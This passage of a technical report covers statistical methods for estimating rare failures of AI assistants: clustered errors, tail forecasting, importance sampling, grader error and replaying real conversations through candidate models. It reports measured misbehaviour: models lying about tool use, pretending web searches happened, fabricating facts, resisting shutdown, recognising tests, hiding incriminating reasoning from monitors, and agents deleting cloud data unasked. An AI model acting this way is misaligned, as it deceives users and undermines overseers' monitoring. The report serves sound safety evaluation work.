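An overall failure rate of one in a million can mean that one prompt in a million fails every time, or that every prompt fails once in a million replies. A random test with one reply per prompt is equally likely to miss the failure in both cases, but there are better ways than random testing to look for each kind of failure.

If the assistant always gets the question about the missing policyholder wrong, the insurer would need about 600,000 random prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. But an employee who thought to ask that question would see the failure in the first reply.

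Any employee would think to include the question about changing an address, but if the model gets one reply in 10,000 wrong, the insurer would have to collect 30,000 replies to that one question to have a 95% chance of seeing a wrong one.

### Many replies to few prompts

Suppose the insurer samples 100 replies to each of 100 random prompts, and all 10,000 are clean. The test can't rule out a failure rate of about 3%, because if 3% of all prompts failed every time, there would still be a 4.8% chance that none of them was among the 100 chosen. Applying the rule of three to all 10,000 replies would give a bound of 0.03%, which is a hundred times too low. That bound would hold if the insurer tested 10,000 different prompts with one reply each, whether the failures were concentrated in some prompts or spread across all of them.

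When a test does find failures, a clustered standard error accounts for replies that belong together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for questions that come in related groups, and it works in the same way for several replies to one prompt. If $G_{c,i}$ is 1 when reply $i$ to prompt $c$ fails and 0 when it does not, $\bar G$ is the overall failure rate and $n$ the total number of replies, then

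$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (G_{c,i}-\bar G)\Big)^2}.$$

The formula adds up the deviations for each prompt before squaring them, so failures that pile up on a few prompts make the error larger. Suppose the insurer samples five replies to each of 200 questions and finds 20 failures, a rate of 2%:

| Where the 20 failures fall | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
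|---|---|---|
| 20 questions that fail once each | 0.44 points | 0.42 points |
| 4 questions that fail every time | 0.44 points | 0.99 points |

Miller computed the clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on real benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages of text, the clustered error was about three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has the same math problems in many languages, it was almost twice as large. The insurer should likewise treat all paraphrases of a question as one cluster.

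A planner can use Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, to estimate in advance how much precision is lost by sampling several replies per prompt. With $K$ replies per prompt and a correlation $\rho$ between replies to the same prompt, the variance of the estimate is $1+\rho(K-1)$ times what it would be if all the replies were independent. If $\rho$ is 0.5 and $K$ is 100, the factor is 50.5, so 10,000 replies give about the same precision as 198 independent ones.

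Miller also splits the variance of the estimated failure rate into a part from the choice of prompts and a part from the random replies. For $m$ prompts with $K$ replies each,

$$\text{variance}=\frac{V_{\text{prompts}}}{m}+\frac{V_{\text{replies}}}{mK}.$$

If the insurer is limited to 10,000 replies in total, $mK$ is fixed, and the variance is lowest with as many prompts as possible and one reply to each. More replies per prompt help when prompts are scarce, for example because employees have to check each one. In an example from Miller, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, using two replies per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and adding more replies can cut it by at most two thirds.

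Clustered standard errors are unreliable with few clusters. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that intervals based on these errors can fail on small test sets. The 2025 paper favours a Bayesian model that treats the clusters explicitly. The software library *evalci* (2026) instead redraws whole clusters at random many times and measures how much the result varies. If no replies fail, both the formula and the redrawing give a standard error of zero, which would suggest perfect certainty. The insurer should then apply the rule of three to the number of prompts instead of replies.

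### Forecasting the worst prompts

The rule of three uses only the verdicts. Two prompts may both have clean replies in the test although one has an elicitation probability of 1% and the other of one in a billion. Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast how a model will behave on many more prompts than the developer has tested. They forecast three measures of risk:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ prompts.
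- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of $n$ prompts gets one reply.

All of them depend on $Q_p(n)$, the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. For a million prompts, the highest elicitation probability should be near $Q_p(1{,}000{,}000)$. The forecast works as follows:

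1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. A higher probability always gives a higher score. With natural logarithms, one in a million becomes −2.63, one in 10,000 becomes −2.22, and 50% becomes 0.37.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate for each the share $S$ of all prompts that would score higher. In a test of 1,000 prompts, this runs from about 0.1% for the highest score to about 1% for the tenth.
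4. Fit a straight line, $\log S=a\psi+b$, by least squares. The slope $a$ is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
5. Extend the line to the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, and convert this score back to a probability.

For the last step, set $S=1/n$ and write $Q_\psi(n)$ for the score at that point:

$$-\log n=a\,Q_\psi(n)+b\quad\Rightarrow\quad Q_\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a},\qquad Q_p(n)=e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}.$$

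The paper prints $\log n-b$ where this report has $\log n+b$, but the minus sign doesn't follow from the paper's previous line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses the plus sign when it restates the method.

As an invented example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. A line through these two points has $a\approx-5.68$ and $b\approx-19.5$, and it gives these forecasts:

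| Prompts in use | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

With the sign as printed, the last forecast would be 99.7%. Errors of that size would have been obvious in the experiments, so the sign is probably wrong only in the text.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, which deals with the highest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values follows one of three distributions. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, $\log S$ approaches a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel case by analogy with the way training loss falls as computing power grows. The analogy makes the line plausible but doesn't prove it, so the case for the method depends on how well it predicts real data.

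For their main test, they had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. They then used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared their method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

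| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, yet 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal method did so 72% of the time. The line is therefore safer, although its forecasts tend to be too high.

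These experiments mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, because a computer can calculate that without sampling replies. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were much higher than in the other experiments and the largest set had 10,000 prompts. They also applied the method to 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants, forecasting how likely a model given the worst of them would be to choose a misaligned answer, such as resisting shutdown. Those forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method.

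### What the line can miss

Jones and colleagues draw the test prompts and the later prompts from the same distribution, so the forecast doesn't cover shifted prompts such as the insurer's new questions about pets. Even without a shift, a rare kind of prompt may be missing from the test by chance, and the line then describes only the common kinds.

Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error into parts. Random noise in the highest scores usually makes a ten-point forecast too high, which may explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates. If the true relationship curves, the forecast may be too high or too low. If a rare, risky kind of prompt is missing from the test, the forecast is too low.

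A test on real prompts produced serious underestimates. It used prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

Using more than ten points reduces the noise. In simulations where the line was perfectly straight and deployment had about eight times as many prompts as the test, going from 10 points to 50 cut the expected squared error by 78%. But the test has to be large enough for all the points to come from its extreme end, and the top 50 of 100 prompts are half the test. More points also don't help if the test is missing a whole kind of prompt.

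The insurer can check the method on its own data. It can take 50,000 old prompts, use a random 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability in the full set, and then measure the rest. If the forecast is too low, the insurer should not trust the method for a million prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum go further and fine-tune the model so that its scores follow the line, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial tasks. In one of these tasks, a model had to keep a password secret. Without the safeguard that stops training from raising the risk, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

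### Thousands of replies to the same request

The forecast needs elicitation probabilities, which take many samples to measure when they are tiny. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without any tricks to get around refusals. To show how much a single reply can miss, they took one greedy reply to each request, then 10,000 replies at a temperature of 1. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply.

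| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% figure for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply in 10,000 attempts, not the share of replies that were harmful. For most of these requests, harmful replies were rare. The ranking of models also depended on the number of replies per request. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few replies, but less safe after about 1,000.

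The grader may have wrongly flagged some of these replies. If it did this for one harmless reply in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful reply even if the model never gave one. Olmo's result suggests the grader was more accurate than that. If it made mistakes equally often for every model, those mistakes could account for at most 17.9% of requests, so most of Llama's 74.0% would be real.

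### Importance sampling

To avoid sampling 10,000 replies to every request, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw replies from a helper model, an altered version of the model that fails more often, and then correct for the alteration. The insurer would do something similar if it tested extra storm tickets and gave them less weight in the average. Here the weights apply to replies instead of prompts. If $P_M(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the tested model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P_H(y\mid x)$ is the helper's probability for the same reply, the estimate from $k$ of the helper's replies is

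$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_M(y_i\mid x)}{P_H(y_i\mid x)}\,F(y_i),$$

where $F$ is 1 for a failure, as before.

Suppose the tested model gives a particular bad reply with probability 0.01%, and the helper gives it with probability 20%. Each bad reply from the helper gets a weight of $0.0001/0.2=0.0005$. About 100 of 500 replies from the helper are bad, so the estimate is $100\times0.0005/500=0.0001$, which is correct. With 500 replies from the tested model, the insurer would see no failure 95% of the time.

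In this ideal case, direct sampling would need about 1.25 million replies to be as precise. Real savings are smaller, because failures take many forms with different weights, and a few heavily weighted replies can dominate the estimate. The helper must also be able to produce every failure the tested model can, and should otherwise behave much like that model. Angell and colleagues therefore search for the helper settings that make the estimate most stable. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in replies to harmless questions, and it reduced the number of replies needed most for the rarer behaviour.

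The estimates could be checked only where direct sampling had found a failure. The comparison leaves out requests for which none of the 10,000 sampled replies was harmful, so nobody has confirmed the smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion.

Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 requests in 25 ways, keeping the meaning and making no attempt to trick the tested model. The rewording often changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst of the 25 versions raised Phi-4's probability from about one in a million to 19%.

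Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates exaggerates the differences between wordings, but direct sampling confirmed that many were real. With 100 replies to each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original versions and 61% of the worst rewordings. A very low probability of a harmful reply to one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will respond safely when a customer words the same request differently.

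Angell and colleagues also used the estimates from 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the rest, with good results. But they split the requests at random, so versions of the same request were probably in both parts. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

### Grader errors at tiny rates

A grader that is accurate enough for an ordinary test can make a rare failure impossible to measure. If $\theta$ is the true failure rate, $r$ the share of failures that the grader catches and $f$ the share of good replies that it wrongly flags, the rate it reports is

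$$g=r\theta+f(1-\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad\theta=\frac{g-f}{r-f}.$$

The second equation is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for language models used as graders. If the assistant's true failure rate is 0.01%, a grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good replies will report a rate of 0.109%, almost 11 times the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that false alarms matter far more than missed failures when failures are this rare.

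The correction works only if the insurer knows $f$ very precisely. If people checked the grader's verdicts on 10,000 good replies, the standard error of $f$ would be about 0.03 percentage points, three times the failure rate the insurer is trying to measure. Having people check every flagged reply is better. In a million replies, the grader would flag about 1,090, of which 90 would be real failures.

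Importance sampling is especially sensitive to false alarms. In the example with 500 replies from the helper model, good replies have a weight of about 1.25. One wrongly flagged reply would add $1.25/500$, or 0.25 percentage points, to an estimate that should be 0.01%. Testers should therefore check the flagged replies with the largest weights first.

Missed failures matter most when the test finds none. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimated that a language model grading automated agents on customers' transactions caught only about a fifth of the kinds of problem present. In one batch the model reported no defects, and the correction could not recover the true rate. The rule of three can still give a bound if the insurer knows from human checks what fraction of failures its grader catches. If the grader catches one failure in five, the bound becomes $3/(0.2n)$. If it then finds no failures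 in a thousand replies, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 15,000 failures a day.

### Testing without the model's internals

The importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues requires the model's weights, because it makes the helper by altering the model's internal workings. The forecasting method needs either token probabilities or a great many sampled replies. An insurer that fine-tunes a model through another company's service may not have access to the weights or the token probabilities.

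*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and replies. It reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. For example, to estimate how often prompts lead to extremely long replies, the method starts with 100 random prompts and keeps the ten with the longest replies. It then varies those ten to get 100 prompts whose replies are all at least as long as the shortest of the ten, and repeats the process. If 30 of the 100 prompts exceed the length limit after two such rounds, the estimated probability is $0.1\times0.1\times0.3=0.3\%$.

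Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models for excessive length and repetition, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for excessive length alone, using as few as 200 evaluations. The results depend on the program's prompts, which it makes by picking random points in another model's numerical representation of tokens and turning them into text. These prompts are unlikely to resemble what customers write, so Eshra and colleagues say that the probabilities can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often a behaviour occurs in use.

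The method also needs a score that rises gradually as replies get closer to the failure. Reply length works well, but a yes-or-no score, such as whether a reply leaks a medical file, doesn't measure partial progress. Because the method uses greedy decoding, it finds rare prompts that fail but not common prompts that fail once in 10,000 replies.

For such prompts, an insurer without access to the model's internals has to sample repeatedly. To rule out failure rates above one in 10,000 on each of the 20 common questions where a wrong answer would do the most harm, it needs 30,000 replies per question with no failures, or 600,000 in total. That is less than a day's traffic, so the assistant can produce the replies quickly, but the insurer also has to grade them.

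## Replaying real conversations through the candidate model

The calculations for rare failures assume that the test prompts resemble what customers send. A developer that already runs an assistant has such prompts in its logs. It can cut off a stored conversation after a customer message, have the candidate model write the next reply, and grade that reply. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI call this deployment simulation. Their study of the GPT-5 models is the main public evidence on how well it works.

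### The five steps

1. **Sample past conversations.** The developer draws user messages at random from recent use of the deployed model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which gives a prefix, and drops everything after it.
2. **Write new replies.** The candidate model answers each prefix under conditions as close as possible to real use, with the same system prompt, decoding parameters and tools.
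3. **Look for new failures.** An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Forecast the rates.** The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the grader's instructions and counts. The share of replies with a given failure is the forecast for real use.
5. **Check the forecast.** After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model. The developer then sees whether it missed a kind of failure, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

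Williams and colleagues write $X\to Y$ for a simulation in which candidate $X$ answers prefixes from conversations with the older model $Y$. The method uses the failure rate in that simulation, $r(X\to Y)$, to estimate $r(X)$, the failure rate once $X$ is in use.

The candidate generates only one reply per prefix, and the earlier replies in the conversation still come from the old model. Replay can therefore miss failures that build up over several of the candidate's own replies. In preliminary experiments, however, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

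Replay differs from other tests mainly in where the prompts come from and who sees the replies:

| Test | Source of the prompts | Who sees the candidate's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written test | the testers' ideas | testers |
| Hard-prompt set | real conversations in which earlier models failed | testers |
| Replay | a random sample of past conversations | testers |
| Shadow test | live messages, copied as they arrive | testers, while the old system answers the customer |
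| Live trial | live messages | some of the customers |

Only replay, shadow tests and live trials use prompts in their natural proportions. A hard-prompt set may also miss failures that are new in the candidate, because the set is built from prompts that older models failed on. A shadow test uses more recent prompts than a replay, but testers must wait for customers to write them. Only a live trial, such as a staged release, shows how customers respond to the candidate, and it exposes them to the candidate's mistakes.

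### What the GPT-5 study found

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They made forecasts for the last three releases in 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine covered behaviour such as lying about tools or presenting uncertain information as certain. A GPT-5 model graded the final reply in each conversation.

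The study compared the forecasts with two simpler ones. One assumed that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. The other took scores on OpenAI's set of hard prompts, which covers nine of the content categories, and converted them into rates in actual use with a line fitted to three earlier models.

Replay predicted the direction of large changes well. Across the three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases that the hard prompts also covered. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). In three of the hard prompts' six misses, they showed no change because no model produced any extremist content in response to them. In real use, such content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 replies per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

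The forecasts were also fairly close in size to the realised rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7. Forecast and realised rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some failures are always far more common than others and almost any sensible forecast gets that order right. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation with the realised rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 if GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the forecast.

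Replay did not do better overall than assuming no change. The table shows five of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in replies per 100,000:

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

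Replay gave a very accurate forecast of the rate of lying about tools, which no one could have predicted from the old rate. For calculator hacking, replay predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, making the forecast 21 times too low.

For the formal comparison, the study scored each forecast $p$ by the negative log-likelihood of what happened. If $k$ of $n$ real replies failed, the score per reply is

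$$-\frac{k}{n}\log p-\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)\log(1-p),$$

and lower is better. Replay had the better score in 11 of 20 categories but a slightly worse average. The test of whether it beat the old rates gave a p-value of 0.66, which is no support at all. A few common failures dominate this average. Fabricated facts and calculator hacking cost replay more than it gained from lying about tools, although even without calculator hacking its average would have been slightly worse.

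Williams and colleagues point out that replay won in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in only 3 of the other 9. This favors replay, since developers mostly want warning of large changes. But nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, so a developer can't trust replay only for those.

### When the forecasts were made

Williams and colleagues registered their first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use but no one on the team had inspected the outcomes. After inspecting the outcomes, the team found and corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures, both of which had favoured replay. One was a transcription error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7.

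| Version | p-value against no change | p-value against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April, after the update | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The paper's main results use the April forecasts with the corrected comparison figures. These forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcomes, but after OpenAI had released the model. The March forecasts already existed at release, but they did not convincingly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues say that the final result against the hard prompts should not count as confirmation, even though its p-value is below 0.05. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were made entirely in hindsight. There is good evidence that replay can detect changes that hard prompts miss, but little evidence yet from forecasts made early enough to use in a release decision.

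### Why forecasts miss

A forecast can be wrong because customers' conversations change between the sample and the release, or because the simulation differs from the real service. To separate these, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4 after its release. In their notation, the error splits into two factors:

$$\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X\to X)}}_{\text{prefix error}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(X\to X)}{r(X)}}_{\text{environment error}}.$$

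Suppose the insurer forecasts from its replay that the new assistant will leave out a deadline in 0.6% of replies, but the real rate turns out to be 2%. The insurer then replays the new assistant's own conversations and gets 0.8%. The prefix error is $0.6/0.8=0.75$ and the environment error is $0.8/2=0.4$. Their product is 0.3, so the forecast was 30% of the true rate, mostly because something in the simulation was unrealistic. If the two errors had been 2 and 0.5, they would have canceled out and the forecast would have been right by luck.

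For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves users, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can repair its own software but can't control what customers write. Their explanation is also consistent with the faults in Claude's serving software that Anthropic's tests had missed.

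The insurer can measure the environment error before release by replaying the current model's conversations through that same model. If the simulated failure rate differs clearly from the real one, the insurer should repair the simulation before testing the candidate.

The age of the conversations matters too. Under a single GPT-5 model, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week than they changed with the next release, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods and now think the most recent conversations would have been better. For the insurer, this means replaying conversations from last month rather than last year, unless it expects a seasonal rush such as storm claims.

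### Finding a failure that nobody had listed

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. Someone would have had to imagine this behaviour to write a test for it. When Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, they found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have learned of it before release.

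This worked as long as the old conversations included questions that gave the new model an opportunity for calculator hacking, even if they contained no examples of it. The insurer's archive could expose the "LEGACY" problem in the same way if some of the replayed messages had that header.

Finding one relatively common failure in hindsight is only limited evidence that such audits are sensitive. An audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, and the study concludes that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. This conclusion assumes that the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, which nobody has verified for less conspicuous failures.

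### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

Williams and colleagues tested whether models recognise a replay as a test by giving a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete records of GPT-5.2's work and asking whether each came from real use or an evaluation. The copy labelled as evaluations 5.38% of the real conversations, 5.12% of the simulated ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of the records in each of six groups of conventional tests. It relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or instructions to write a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mislabelled mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

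A second measure was metagaming, which OpenAI defined in an earlier post as reasoning about grading or oversight beyond the task as presented. Such reasoning counts even if the model doesn't believe it is being tested or is wrong about what earns a good grade. A monitor found it in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of simulated ones, and between 0.84% and 76% of conventional tests, depending on the group of tests. The post reports that reasoning about being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% in conventional tests during a part of training for o3, an older OpenAI model, that included no alignment tests. More training of this kind could therefore make conventional tests less reliable.

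The comparison has some gaps. It left out the hard-prompt set, whose prompts also come from real conversations. OpenAI says many of its conventional tests use such prompts and don't have the problem. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations, whereas a candidate model continues its predecessor's and might notice the difference in style. Finally, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't detect suspicions the model doesn't write down.

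### Simulated tools

Replay is harder when the assistant uses tools. Suppose a customer asked in March whether her policy was active, and the insurer cancelled it in April. If the candidate looks up her record in May, it will retrieve different information than the old assistant did. If the candidate can also cancel policies, replaying an old request with live tools could cancel one by mistake.

To avoid this, Williams and colleagues had another model play the part of the tools. They tested the idea on about 120,000 programming tasks that OpenAI employees had given to its coding agent, Codex. A simple simulator was unconvincing. When a GPT-5.4 model had to choose between a real and a simulated continuation, it took the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator more to work with:

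- the original conversation, so that an identical request could get an identical result
- a copy of the program files as they stood at the time, in which it could safely run commands
- a database of past requests to tools and their results
- read-only access to network services

With all of these, the simulated continuation won 49.5% of the comparisons, about what guessing would give. Simulated misbehaviour rates for GPT-5.4 were roughly within the error bars of the real ones. But the researchers had refined the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, and another judge might spot differences that this one missed. In OpenAI's next trial, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated continuations won 42% of the time.

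The insurer's case is much simpler. Its assistant mostly looks up policy records, so the insurer can store each result with the conversation and return it during replay. It needs a simulator only when the candidate looks up something that the old assistant did not.

### Public conversations for outsiders

An outside auditor has no access to a company's logs, but may be able to use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and explicitly agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three GPT-5 models to forecast how often each would misbehave. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. When they used the WildChat forecasts to predict which of two models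 would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five models. Across 19 categories, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. For the eight categories of misaligned behaviour, the average error was a factor of 3.6 when the grader could read the model's reasoning and 4.0 when it could not, as is usual for outsiders. Replaying WildChat conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, even though the conversations were more than a year older than the model.

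Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large in six categories they associate with agents, which use tools and work through longer tasks, as in the other categories. This figure is hard to reconcile with an average factor of 3.6, since these six make up most of the eight misalignment categories. A few extreme ratios probably account for the 37. The weakness still matters even for an ordinary support assistant, because the six categories include fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty.

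WildChat's conversations are also short. About two thirds of the sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Almost none will be about burst pipes. An outsider can use WildChat to roughly compare general models, but it can't replace an insurer's own conversations.

### Use in system cards and outside scrutiny

OpenAI had already published experimental estimates of this kind for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in its system cards, which describe a new model's safety tests. After the study, it gave them a larger role. In the card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on the same kind of conversations, so that errors in the simulation would partly cancel. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, but 40% more sexual content (0.07% of replies instead of 0.05%). OpenAI judged that this did not change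 the model's overall risk.

In the card, OpenAI used a significance level of 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories. With about 20 categories, as in the study, one would expect around two apparent changes by chance alone, and OpenAI named four. To check the environment, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations through GPT-5.5 and found median errors of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. It had changed the simulation too much to check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, so the fifth step was missing for that release. A developer that improves its simulation should keep the old version running until it has checked the old forecasts.

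For coding agents, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of real use inside OpenAI showed an increase of similar size.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the opposite trend for the next model. In a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for such serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks differ from customers', so the result mainly concerns risk inside the company. Some of the drop could also come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects, because it judges misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra is less likely to write incriminating things there. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since Astra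 also did better in tests that looked at its actions.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, and few outsiders have assessed it. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% and the method's main limitations, but quoted no outside expert and left out the comparison with the previous model's rates. No other large developer seems to have published a similar check of forecasts against its own traffic. Until one does, it is hard to know how much of the accuracy depends on OpenAI's graders and on how similar successive GPT-5 models are.

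### What a small developer can do

An insurer with a few thousand stored conversations can still use replay. The precision of a measured failure rate depends mainly on the number of failures found. With $k$ failures, the relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$. OpenAI would expect 10 failures in 200,000 conversations if the rate were 5 in 100,000, and the insurer would expect 10 in 2,500 if the rate were 0.4%. With 10 failures, either estimate would have a relative standard error of about 32%. A small log is therefore enough to measure common failures, but not rare ones such as leaked medical files.

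Comparing two models takes fewer conversations if both answer the same prefixes. Only the prefixes on which exactly one model fails then say anything about which is better. Suppose that there are 15 of these among 2,500, and that the candidate is the one that fails on 12. If the models were equally good, the candidate would do that badly only 1.8% of the time:

$$\frac{\binom{15}{12}+\binom{15}{13}+\binom{15}{14}+\binom{15}{15}}{2^{15}}=\frac{576}{32768}\approx 0.018.$$

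Employees can read all 15 pairs of replies in an hour and remove most of the grader's false alarms from the comparison. The insurer should count prefixes from the same conversation as one cluster.

Before its first release, the insurer has no conversations with an assistant, only tickets that customers sent to its employees. It has to leave out the 20,000 tickets it used for training, since the model may have memorised the answers. It should remove the ticket header unless the website will add it, and put the website's system prompt before each ticket. It can then reweight the results by subject and length to match the questions it expects. The tickets will still differ from real chats, because people write differently to a chatbot than to an employee and ask more follow-up questions when the answer comes at once.

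A shadow test can close part of this gap. For two weeks, the insurer could send the candidate a copy of each website message while employees continue to answer the customers. The insurer would then have current questions in customers' own words, including questions about pet policies, and an employee's answer to compare with each of the candidate's replies. Someone should read these replies promptly at first, because a serious failure may show up on the first day. The test still won't show how customers would have responded to the candidate's replies.

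A company with no support tickets or customers has to start with invented questions and public conversations. It can replay the same few thousand WildChat conversations through the model before and after fine-tuning to see whether general behaviour, such as refusals, has changed. It can't use this comparison to predict its own product's failure rate, so its first real estimate will have to come from a small live trial.

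### Privacy and consent

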